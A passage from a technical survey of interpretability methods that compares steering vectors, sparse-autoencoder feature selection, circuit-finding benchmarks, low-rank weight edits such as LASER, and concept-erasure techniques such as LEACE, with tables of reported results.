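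To find these vectors for the tests on corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction and shutdown), the researchers computed 12 singular vectors and 12 MELBO vectors from a single prompt, with layer 7 as the earlier layer and layer 32 as the later one. They then measured how much each vector moved the logits on the test questions, and kept the one whose effect was large and grew steadily with the vector's strength. For the Jacobian method, this was vector 9 of the 12. The researchers therefore used the gradient to generate candidates and the measured effect to choose among them. The singular values were nearly equal beyond about the fifth vector, so vector 9 is probably a somewhat arbitrary mixture of several directions.

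Choosing from 12 candidates on the test questions gives both methods an advantage over CAA, which had only one vector, but does not obviously favour either of the two over the other. CAA had more data (150 prompts), but computing singular vectors from 32 prompts instead of one hardly changed the results, so extra data may not have helped much.

At large strengths, both the singular vectors and the MELBO vectors often stopped the model from giving a clear answer, while CAA never did. The choice of layer may partly explain this. CAA steered at layer 22, and activations are usually much larger in later layers, so a vector of the same length is a smaller relative change there than at layer 7. Each method moved the model's answer to the typical question in the intended direction but left many answers on the wrong side.

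The arithmetic test used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning. The prompt asked questions such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?" after examples that stated only the final answer. The model copied this format and guessed, and was right about 6% of the time, although it could multiply two numbers directly with 97.5% accuracy. The researchers searched all 378 pairs of layers. The best vector they found, the second singular vector from layer 7 to layer 25, made the model write out its steps and raised accuracy to 90%. They then tested this vector and another good one on other problems:

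| Steering | Similar to the original | Two-digit addition | Three variables | Chained operations | Easy word problems | Hard word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.5% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 11.2% | 96.0% | 79.0% |
| vector from layers 7 and 25 | 80.0% | 71.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 94.4% | 68.0% |
| vector from layers 9 and 18 | 82.5% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% | 54.0% |

The fall from 90% to 80% on similar problems is expected after picking the best of hundreds of candidates. The loss on hard word problems is a side effect, but a weaker push might have reduced it, since the researchers had tuned the strength for the variable format. The test also doesn't show whether the Jacobian beats MELBO at arithmetic, because MELBO's improvement from 11% to 63% came from a different model. The two results show only that both methods can find a vector of this kind.

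The researchers also checked whether the useful direction appears in the model's ordinary activity. On arithmetic prompts, the unsteered activations extended 3.7 times as far along it as along a random direction. For the top singular vector of the same pair of layers, which did not help with arithmetic, the ratio was 0.34. This fits the earlier point that the Jacobian contains no information about which states occur. However, the other useful vector had a higher ratio on word problems without any mathematics (5.4) than on arithmetic (2.2), so the ratio alone doesn't identify what a direction is for.

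### Choosing sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder supplies a dictionary of directions, so the researcher only has to choose which to use. Guo and colleagues compared rules for choosing them in GPT-2, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, on 11 tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting. The gradient rule uses the first-order estimate, which they call attribution. The other rules use only the recorded activations and outputs. They include the correlation between a feature's activation and the output, the feature's weight in a linear probe that predicts the output, and a more elaborate importance statistic called FDFI.

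For steering steps of a quarter of a standard deviation of the feature, the gradient predicted the effect almost exactly, with a median ratio of measured to estimated effect between 1.000 and 1.001 in every model. The probe weights typically overestimated the effect by a factor of 130 to 400. When the step grew to the feature's largest observed activation, about the most that ordinary text produces, the gradient still had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that size, the measured effect per unit of steering differed from the gradient's estimate by more than half for most features.

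Guo and colleagues then tested how often each rule gave the top rank to the feature with the largest measured steering effect. Each steering step was as large as the feature's largest activation. They drew the candidates in each group from the features FDFI had selected.

| Model | Groups of candidates | Gradient correct | FDFI correct | Probe weight correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
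| Gemma-2-2B | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The gradient found the best feature in 16 of 28 groups, compared with 3 for FDFI and 1 for the probe weight. Simply running every candidate would have found it in all 28, since that is how the researchers defined the right answer. For a short list, then, there is little reason to rely on the estimate. (The counts don't show how far behind the best feature the gradient's choice was in the other 12 groups, so the loss may be small.)

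The researchers also let each rule pick up to 10 features per task on one set of prompts, then ablated those features together on another set. The features with the largest gradient attributions had a larger average effect than those picked by correlation, rank tests or probe weight in every combination of model and task. This remained true on average after dividing each effect by the size of the change, so larger activations alone don't explain the advantage. The gradient-selected features also had a larger effect than those picked by FDFI in three models, but in Gemma-2-2B the FDFI features had the larger effect, by 0.21 standard deviations of the answer's log probability.

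These results are good evidence for using gradients instead of correlations. They are weaker evidence on whether gradients do better than a search by measured effect, because none of the rules for choosing sets involved running the ablations.

### What refinement adds to a gradient ranking

*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* tests this more directly. Its method, DSI, ranks neurons by a gradient and then refines the selection, so one can see what the refinement contributes by stopping after the ranking.

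The researchers used 12 tasks, such as translating a word into French or picking out the fruit from a list. A model usually solves these after ten worked examples but often fails without any. The aim is to change a few attention-head outputs at the last token so that the model solves the task with no examples at all:

1. For each neuron, subtract its average activation without worked examples from its average with them.
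2. Multiply this difference by the average gradient of the right answer's logit, and keep the n neurons with the largest products.
3. Run the model with these neurons changed, compute the cross-entropy loss of its answer, and adjust which neurons to change and by how much. Repeat for up to 50 steps, with several restarts.

Step 2 uses a stabilised gradient, which changes how backpropagation handles the functions that most often make gradients unreliable. For example, it replaces an activation function's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. For min(1, h) at h = 3, the slope is 0 but the ratio is 1/3, which is the average slope between 0 and 3.

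The table gives the share of correct answers with 64 neurons. Abstractive tasks require an answer that isn't in the prompt, while extractive tasks require the model to pick the answer from the prompt.

| Model and tasks | Ordinary gradient | Stabilised gradient | Stabilised gradient and refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, abstractive | 65% | 66% | 89% |
| Qwen3 8B, abstractive | 59% | 53% | 87% |
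| Gemma 3 4B, abstractive | 74% | 72% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, extractive | 56% | 73% | 98% |
| Qwen3 8B, extractive | 51% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 4B, extractive | 78% | 74% | 96% |

Refinement helped in every row, by 25 percentage points on average. The average gain fell to 10 points with 2,560 to 4,096 neurons, depending on the model, so refinement matters most when the researcher can change only a few neurons. The benefit of the stabilised gradient is less clear. Without refinement, it did worse than the ordinary gradient in three of the six rows, although the paper describes its contribution as consistent.

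Part of the gain comes from refinement giving each neuron its own strength, while the gradient-only versions multiply all the changes by one shared factor. Keeping the original 64 neurons and refining only their strengths would separate this effect from that of better selection.

There is some evidence that both matter. In the French translation task, the researchers changed neurons from among the 16 with the highest estimates in Llama, one at a time, and some of them lowered the logit of the right answer. When they changed neurons in pairs, the best strength for one often differed from the best strength for the other. A ranking that treats neurons separately can't account for these interactions.

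DSI also did much better than function vectors, an older method that adds one dense steering vector to the residual stream. Even at the best layer for each task, function vectors averaged 57% and 63% on the two kinds of task in Llama, and 33% and 43% in Qwen.

### Circuits and variables

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on two problems. The first is to find the *circuit* for a task, meaning the connections between components that the model needs to do it. The second is to find the part of a state that carries a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list. Gradient attribution did best on circuits, and DAS did best on variables.

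To test a circuit C, the benchmark keeps the connections in C as they are and gives all the others their values from a contrasting input. With m as the difference between two answers' logits, the faithfulness of the circuit is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every connection replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference. Each method has to supply circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. The score is the area between the curve of f against size and the line f = 1, so lower is better.

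| Method | Names task, GPT-2 | Names task, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| real patch of every connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| attribution with five averaged gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| trained mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The averaged gradients had the best results overall. Surprisingly, they beat real patches, whose effects they are meant to estimate. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Real patches take so long that the researchers used fewer examples. The researchers also patched each connection separately, and the effect of removing many connections together can differ from the sum of the separate effects. But attribution patching also treats connections separately, so the second reason can't explain the gap alone.

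The result looks even odder when the methods are tested on a model that the researchers had trained to contain a known circuit. They measured how often each method ranked a true connection above a false one, where chance is 0.5. Attribution patching scored 0.73 and real patches scored 0.28. Too few examples should push a score towards 0.5, not well below it, so the poor results for real patches may also have some other cause.

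The trained mask is closer to selecting for the largest effect. It assigns every connection a number between 0 and 1 and trains all the numbers together to preserve the model's behaviour with few connections. Training them together accounts for interactions between connections, but the mask did no better than averaged gradients and needed too much memory for the larger models.

For variables, the score is interchange intervention accuracy. The table gives it in percent for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The "carry" is the 1 carried to the tens column when adding two-digit numbers.

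| Method | Position of the answer | Continent of a city | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| trained mask over the state's coordinates | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| trained mask over principal components | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| trained mask over sparse-autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| whole state | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS led on nearly all variables in this part of the benchmark. One exception was the carry in Gemma-2-2B, where DAS reached only 35% at its best layer and the masks reached 43% to 44%. Mueller and colleagues regard all the Gemma results for this variable as no better than chance, and suggest that the model may not have a carry variable or may represent it nonlinearly. When the variable was the final answer, replacing the whole state at the best layer was right 100% of the time, so isolating part of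 the state could add little.

DAS does well partly because it trains directly on the benchmark's score. This accuracy score doesn't penalise inflated effects, but the squared error used for the names task does. On that task, DAS had a slightly lower error than the mask on single coordinates for the position of the repeated name (2.20 compared with 2.22) and a larger advantage for the name itself (2.08 compared with 2.35).

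Finding a circuit and finding the directions that carry a variable call for different methods because the candidates differ. A circuit consists of connections that the architecture already defines. There may be a great many, but one backward pass estimates all their effects, and the ranking only has to separate important connections from unimportant ones. The directions that carry a variable have to be constructed, and intervening on them has to change one thing and leave others alone. A subspace can be trained to do this with examples in which the right answer should *not* change, which provide information that the average effect of a connection does not contain.

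However, this doesn't show that gradients are bad at finding directions, because none of the five methods in the second table selects features with a first-order estimate. The benchmark doesn't test the top eigenvectors of M, for example.

### Steering against prompting

AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, also tests simply asking the model to change what it writes. It covers 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A judge model gives each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for how clearly it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0.

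| Method | What determines the intervention | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| prompting | instruction written by another model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | training on the desired responses | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | training on the desired responses and on detecting the concept | 0.543 |
| difference of means | states and concept labels | 0.239 |
| sparse-autoencoder feature | dictionary direction with a matching label | 0.165 |
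| principal component | states on texts that express the concept | 0.105 |
| linear probe | states and concept labels | 0.098 |
| supervised steering vector | training on the desired responses | 0.026 |

Prompting did best, and the best single-direction method trained the direction with the intervention in place. The probe and the difference of means detected concepts in text about equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. This fits the earlier distinction between filters, such as a probe's weights, and patterns.

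Optimisation did not help in every case. The supervised steering vector, in the last row, did worst of all and scored only 0.001 on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Yang and colleagues later tested the same method on the same layer and found that it expressed concepts better than the difference of means. The two studies used different training data and chose the steering strength differently, so the near-zero score is probably due more to the set-up than to the method.

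AxBench also tested two gradient attribution methods, but only for detecting concepts. It has no steering vector chosen by a gradient criterion.

### Counting the side effects

AxBench measures damage only through fluency and relevance. SteerScope, a suite by Yang and colleagues, adds nine measures, including general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and truthfulness, and covers 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. For each measure, they subtract the steered score from the unsteered one, reversing the sign where a lower score is better, and divide by the range of the scale. They average all 11 results into a composite score. A composite of 0.12 means the measures got worse by an average of 12% of their range.

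No activation-steering method made either model express the concept more strongly than prompting did unless it also had larger side effects. The strongest case was A-PSR, which adds a learned direction at every layer and varies the strength from token to token. On Gemma-2-9B, it raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2, with a composite side effect of 0.12. A-PSR beats prompting on AxBench's overall score, so a researcher who looked only at that score would conclude that A-PSR is better.

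Methods that learn an intervention generally had a better trade-off than methods that compute it from activations or take it from a dictionary. The next table shows this for six methods on Gemma-2-2B. Figures outside the last column are changes from the unsteered model on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column, retention, is the improvement in overall score on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts divided by the improvement on English prompts.

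| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| supervised steering vector | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

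For each point of concept gained in English, the difference of means lost 0.84 points of relevance, ReFT-r1 lost 0.47 and prompting lost 0.12. The difference of means expressed the concept just as strongly in other languages as in English but lost more than twice as much relevance, which a test of concept expression alone would not have shown.

The difference of means has one practical advantage when examples are scarce. Yang and colleagues found that it kept a relatively large share of its full effect with only a few examples, while A-PSR and ReFT-r1 needed more data to approach theirs. AxBench and SteerScope both use 144 examples per concept, so their results may favour trained methods more than results from six examples would.

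### What the comparisons hold equal

Differences in rank, strength and compute could explain some of these results. No comparison holds all three equal.

| Comparison | Number of dimensions or parts | Size of the intervention | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| singular vectors and MELBO | equal, one direction | same range of strengths | much less for singular vectors |
| either of these and CAA | equal, one direction | same range, but different layers | not equal |
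| rules for choosing sets of features | up to 10 features each | adjusted for afterwards | one backward pass per prompt for the gradient |
| DSI with and without refinement | equal number of neurons | separate strengths or one shared factor | more for refinement |
| circuits | equal sizes | same replacement values | far more for real patches, even with fewer examples |
| variables | masks may keep any number of features | set by the source state and the subspace | not equal |
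| AxBench | one direction for most methods | best of 14 strengths for each concept | not equal |
| SteerScope | varies by method | whole range of strengths for adjustable methods | not equal |

The methods used unequal compute in both comparisons. The Jacobian's singular vectors nearly matched MELBO with a fraction of the compute, so with equal compute, the Jacobian method could search many more pairs of layers. In DSI, the version that used more compute did better, but its lead might shrink if the gradient-only version used the same compute to test more neurons.

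Strength is the hardest of the three to make equal. AxBench tunes it separately for every concept on five instructions and tests on five others, which is fair to each method but lets the methods make changes of very different sizes. SteerScope's curves compare the methods more evenly because they measure side effects at the same level of concept expression. For the retention figures, though, Yang and colleagues fixed one strength per method and chose it on the same English prompts they used for the English results. For methods with an adjustable strength, this slightly overstates the English improvement and slightly understates retention.

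## How are lasting low-rank edits and erasures chosen?

Ablation, steering and interchange last for only one run. To make an ablation permanent, engineers edit the weights, which adds no computation at run time. They must then choose which matrices to edit as well as which directions to remove.

### Projecting a direction out of the weights

Let r be a unit vector and W a matrix that writes to the residual stream. The edit replaces W by

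W′ = W − r(rᵀW) = (I − rrᵀ)W

so that W no longer writes anything along r, whatever its input. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) lists the matrices that need this edit: the attention and feed-forward output matrices, the embedding matrix and the positional embedding matrix. Any biases that these layers add need it too.

If engineers edit all of them, the model behaves exactly as if they had ablated r in every state at run time. To see why, suppose the state x has no component along r and the next block adds a(x). Ablating the sum gives

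(I − rrᵀ)(x + a(x)) = x + (I − rrᵀ)a(x)

and the right-hand side is what the edited weights compute. Both versions start from an embedding with no component along r, so they agree at every later step.

The equivalence requires the run-time ablation to cover every layer and token position, as it does in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. If only one layer is ablated, later layers can write the component back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore takes a direction fitted at layer 40 of an 80-layer model and ablates it at all 80 layers. The behaviour it studies, called derailing, fell from 21 of 50 responses to 9 on one half of the items, and from 23 of 50 to 5 on the other. The equivalence can also fail in models such as Gemma 2, which rescale a block's output before adding it to the residual stream, because the rescaling can restore a component along r.

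In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) proves a narrower equivalence for a single attention head or feed-forward block. Projecting a direction r out of the component's output matrix gives the same result as projecting r out of its output on every run. In small trained transformers, the two versions differed by at most 0.000008 logits, which is rounding error. They agree even if r is badly estimated, because both use the same r. This edit is weaker than a full ablation, since other components can still write along r.

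### Which matrices to reduce in rank

Another lasting edit lowers the rank of a weight matrix. The singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

with the singular values σ in descending order, and the edit keeps only the first few terms. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found that this can make a model more accurate. Their method, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), tries many combinations of matrix, layer and rank, measures the accuracy of each edited model, and keeps the best. It is effect-maximising selection from a finite pool, although the size of the singular values alone determines which terms go.

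Reducing one layer of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J raised its accuracy on CounterFact, a set of factual questions, from 13.3% to 24.1%. Its predictions on ordinary text became slightly worse, with perplexity (lower is better) rising from 4.8 to between 4.9 and 5.0.

On the questions that the edit fixed, the original model had mostly answered with common words such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the terms that LASER removes, the model produced such words or a wrong answer of the right type. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) attributes the common words to associations between neighbouring words. For example, "the" is likely to follow "in" regardless of the question.

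The search takes a lot of compute. GPT-J has 28 layers with two feed-forward matrices each, and nine levels of reduction make 504 candidates. LASER tests each one on 20% of the dataset and keeps the other 80% for the final result. Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, shorten the search with a gradient:

1. Run 100 examples through the model and backpropagate the loss L to get the gradient G for each matrix. Despite the paper's phrase "a single gradient step", the weights do not change.
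2. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to each singular value, ∂L/∂σᵢ = uᵢᵀGvᵢ.
3. For each matrix, add up the negative slopes among the 20 smallest singular values, and keep the five matrices with the most negative totals.
4. Try nine levels of reduction on each of the five, and keep the one with the best measured accuracy.

The published rule in step 3 seems to have the wrong sign. To first order, removing term i changes the loss by −σᵢ(uᵢᵀGvᵢ), so a negative slope means that removing the term should raise the loss. The rule would make sense if L were a score to maximise, such as the log probability of the right answer. Otherwise it favours matrices whose smallest terms are useful.

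The table compares the variants on GPT-J. Gains are average percentage points over the unedited model on eight tasks. The fourth column leaves out a small epistemic reasoning task, on which choosing edits by testing them on 100 random examples gave about 62% accuracy, compared with 38% using LASER's usual 20% of the data.

| Search | Examples per candidate | Gain, all tasks | Gain, seven tasks | Speed relative to LASER |
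|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASER | 20% of the data | 8.2 | 9.2 | 1 |
| LASER | 100 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 29 |
| gradient ranking | 20% of the data | 5.7 | 6.3 | 10 |
| gradient ranking | 100 | 7.7 | 5.1 | 87 |
| gradient ranking, rows in blocks | 100 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 52 |

The last variant cuts each matrix into 2 to 16 blocks of consecutive rows and reduces each block separately. Sreeram and colleagues emphasise that it is 52 times as fast as LASER and slightly more accurate. But the accuracy advantage comes entirely from the epistemic reasoning task, and without it LASER is ahead by 2.3 points. With 100 examples per candidate, the full search also beats the gradient ranking while keeping about a third of its speed. So the smaller sample accounts for much of the saving, and the gradient saves more time at some cost in accuracy. (The speeds come from counting passes through the network, not from timing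 the programs.)

The ranking did worst at inferring gender from short biographies. LASER reached 97.5%, but the gradient's five candidates did not include the best matrix and reached only 81.0%. One likely reason is the size of the edit. In the full search with row blocks, the best reductions kept only about 4% of a GPT-J matrix on average, so they removed thousands of terms. The slopes of the 20 smallest singular values contain little information about a change that large.

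### Erasing what a linear classifier can read

Concept erasure has a different aim. It changes the states so that no linear classifier can recover a concept from them, for example to stop a model that screens job applications from using an applicant's gender. For the usual convex training losses, a linear classifier can do no better than constant guessing exactly when every class has the same mean state. Three common methods reach this condition in different ways:

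- Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe, ablates the probe's direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until new probes fail. It doesn't guarantee how many rounds this takes or how much unrelated information it removes.
- R-LACE fixes the rank k and plays a classifier against an ablation. The classifier's weights w minimise the loss E[ℓ(wᵀ(I − PPᵀ)h, y)], where y is the class, while P maximises it. An exact solution would be the rank-k ablation that hurts the best linear classifier most, but training may only approximate it.
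- LEACE computes the erasure directly from means and covariances. It guarantees equal class means on the data used to fit it, with the smallest average squared change to the states that achieves this.

For two classes with difference of means δ, overall mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, LEACE replaces h by

h − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

LEACE measures the concept with the filter Σ⁻¹δ and subtracts it along the pattern δ, both introduced in the gradient section. The table shows the difference on the earlier two-channel state (s + n, n), where s is sentiment with mean zero, n is unrelated to sentiment, and a later layer computes x₁ − x₂.

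| Erasure | Remaining state | Can a linear probe read s? | Later layer computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (n + s/2, n + s/2) | yes, with noise | 0 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | no | 0 |
| R-LACE, rank 1 | (0, n) | no | −n |
| LEACE | (n, n) | no | 0 |

In this example, INLP can remove the sentiment only by erasing the whole state. R-LACE preserves n but disrupts the later layer, while LEACE avoids both problems.

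None of the three methods uses the model's output, so a successful erasure doesn't show that the model relied on the concept. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used R-LACE to erase the directions that distinguish correct from incorrect answers in language models. A classifier's ability to detect correct answers fell to chance, which they count as evidence that the directions are necessary. But R-LACE trains the erasure to make linear classifiers fail, so this result mainly shows that the erasure worked. Testing whether the model needs the directions would require measuring how its own answers change.

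A concept can also affect the output after linear classifiers can no longer detect it. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE in the middle of DINOv2, an image model, while training it to tell land birds from water birds. In the training images, land birds always had land backgrounds and water birds always had water backgrounds. At the edited layer, a newly trained linear probe could hardly detect the background (it scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance), but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again. LEACE leaves a difference in covariance, which nonlinear layers can turn back into a difference in means.

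Fel and colleagues penalised the squared slope of the classifier's score along the background direction, E[(gᵀd)²], instead of erasing the background. This penalty and several variants raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 51.6% to at least 93%. With the slope penalty, the model largely stopped using the background, even though the original background direction still detected it almost perfectly.

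The choice of direction also affected accuracy here. With the image model's weights frozen and a related penalty on the product of slope and activation, the difference of means gave about 90% accuracy on the worst group, and a probe's direction gave about 80%.

### When an edit makes two inputs indistinguishable

Khemais analyses weight edits that remove a choice between two ways of handling an input. In the test task, a small transformer sees a list of keys and values and then a query. In the plain format the query shows the key itself, and in the coded format it shows a substitute that the model must decode first. Suppose a score F controls this choice, with a positive value for reading the query as it stands and a negative one for decoding it. Take a plain and a coded query that ask for the same value, with scores 3 and −1. An edit deletes some components' contributions to the score:

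| Deleted from the plain query's score | Deleted from the coded query's score | New scores | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 | still handles both correctly |
| 2 | −2 | 1 and 1 | reads both as plain |
| 4 | 0 | −1 and −1 | decodes both |

The two scores become equal exactly when the deleted components accounted for the whole difference between them, which is 4 here. If the deleted contributions also average zero over the pair, both scores become the original average, 1. Khemais proves that both scores end at that average if and only if both conditions hold. The model then predictably answers one query wrong, because it treats that query in the way that is right for the other.

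The same model explains why patching and ablation can disagree. Suppose two components each contribute 1 to the score on the plain query and −½ on the coded query, so the coded query's total score is −1. Patching one component's plain-query contribution into the coded run raises the score to ½, which changes the model's choice. Ablating that component raises the score only to −½, so the choice stays the same. Patching measures the difference between a component's contributions on the two inputs, while ablation measures its contribution on one of them. Ablation can therefore make a component look dispensable even without self-repair.

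Khemais trained five small transformers on this task and edited their weights. In one of them, editing a single attention head made the model wrongly decode 93% of plain queries, while it still answered 96% of coded ones correctly. Editing the same layer's feed-forward block as well reversed the failure, so the model read 98% of coded queries as plain and answered nearly all plain ones correctly. Under the theory, this reversal can happen only if at least one of the edits violates the conditions. In the larger edit, the deleted contributions were far from cancelling, averaging 6.3 in size compared with an average original score of 4.2. Because adding a component to a successful edit can reverse its effect, a researcher has to measure the combined edit.

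The exact conditions almost never hold in a trained network, so Khemais also derived a version with tolerances. Across 39 edits with 120 pairs each, this version guaranteed a collapse to the predicted side in 10% of cases, while such a collapse occurred in 44.5%. The test is therefore conservative and misses most collapses.

The theory also assumes that deleting one component leaves the others' contributions unchanged, which is false for a head and the feed-forward block that takes its output as input. The larger this interaction was, the less often the theory predicted the edited model's answer (rank correlation −0.83). Khemais withdrew a threshold that had seemed to cleanly separate good predictions from bad ones on the first 14 edits, because it failed on the full set of 39. These tests use tiny models on an artificial task, so they show that such collapses can happen but not how common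 they are in large models.

### Training after an ablation

An ablation may not last if training continues. Fel and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear network in which W encodes the input x, a fixed ablation removes the subspace P, and weights w compute the prediction wᵀ(I − PPᵀ)Wx. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is

(I − PPᵀ)w · E[e xᵀ]

where e is the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction. The first factor has no component in P, so the ablated part of the encoding receives no gradient and stays as it was. But if the removed feature was useful, the error e still correlates with it, and the second factor is nonzero. Training then writes the feature along (I − PPᵀ)w, which is the direction that the next layer already reads.

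For example, let the target be c + 0.8u, where u is the unwanted feature, and let the state be (u, c) with output weights (0.8, 1). Ablating the first coordinate leaves the output c. Training then reduces the error fastest by changing W to write some of u into the second coordinate, so the output becomes c + tu, with t growing towards 0.8. The prediction becomes as good as it was before the ablation, without using the first coordinate. In a larger simulation of this kind, the correlation between u and a coordinate that the output layer uses rose from 0.02 to 0.61. Unlike self-repair within a single run, this recovery changes the weights.

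Both results depend on keeping the ablation in place during training. After a one-off weight edit, later layers may still read r, so further training can also restore the feature along its old direction.

In a residual network, every block before the ablation receives a gradient that pushes it to rebuild the feature. One remedy is to periodically find the feature's new direction and ablate that too. Fel and colleagues tried this in a small nonlinear network whose best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the unwanted feature and 0.652 without it.

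| Training steps between new ablations | Variation in the feature that a linear probe explains | Accuracy just after another ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 90% to 93% | about 0.50 |
| 10 or fewer | at most 1.4% | 0.80 |

With long intervals between ablations, the network rebuilt the feature in directions it shared with useful information, so the next ablation removed both and accuracy fell below 0.652. With short intervals, linear probes failed, but the network still used the feature and a nonlinear probe explained 99% of its variation. The network stored roughly the product of the unwanted feature and a useful one. If both features are symmetric around zero and independent, this product is uncorrelated with either, so a linear erasure doesn't remove it, but a later nonlinear layer can decode it. This experiment used a single random seed, so the intervals at which the behaviour changes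 may differ in other runs.

Some evidence of the linear kind of rebuilding comes from larger models. When Fel and colleagues trained the bird classifier with a penalty on a fixed background direction, the classifier's representation of the background moved to a different direction. They also penalised a language model's reliance on a direction for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. During training, that direction's detection score fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a newly trained linear probe still detected sycophancy perfectly.
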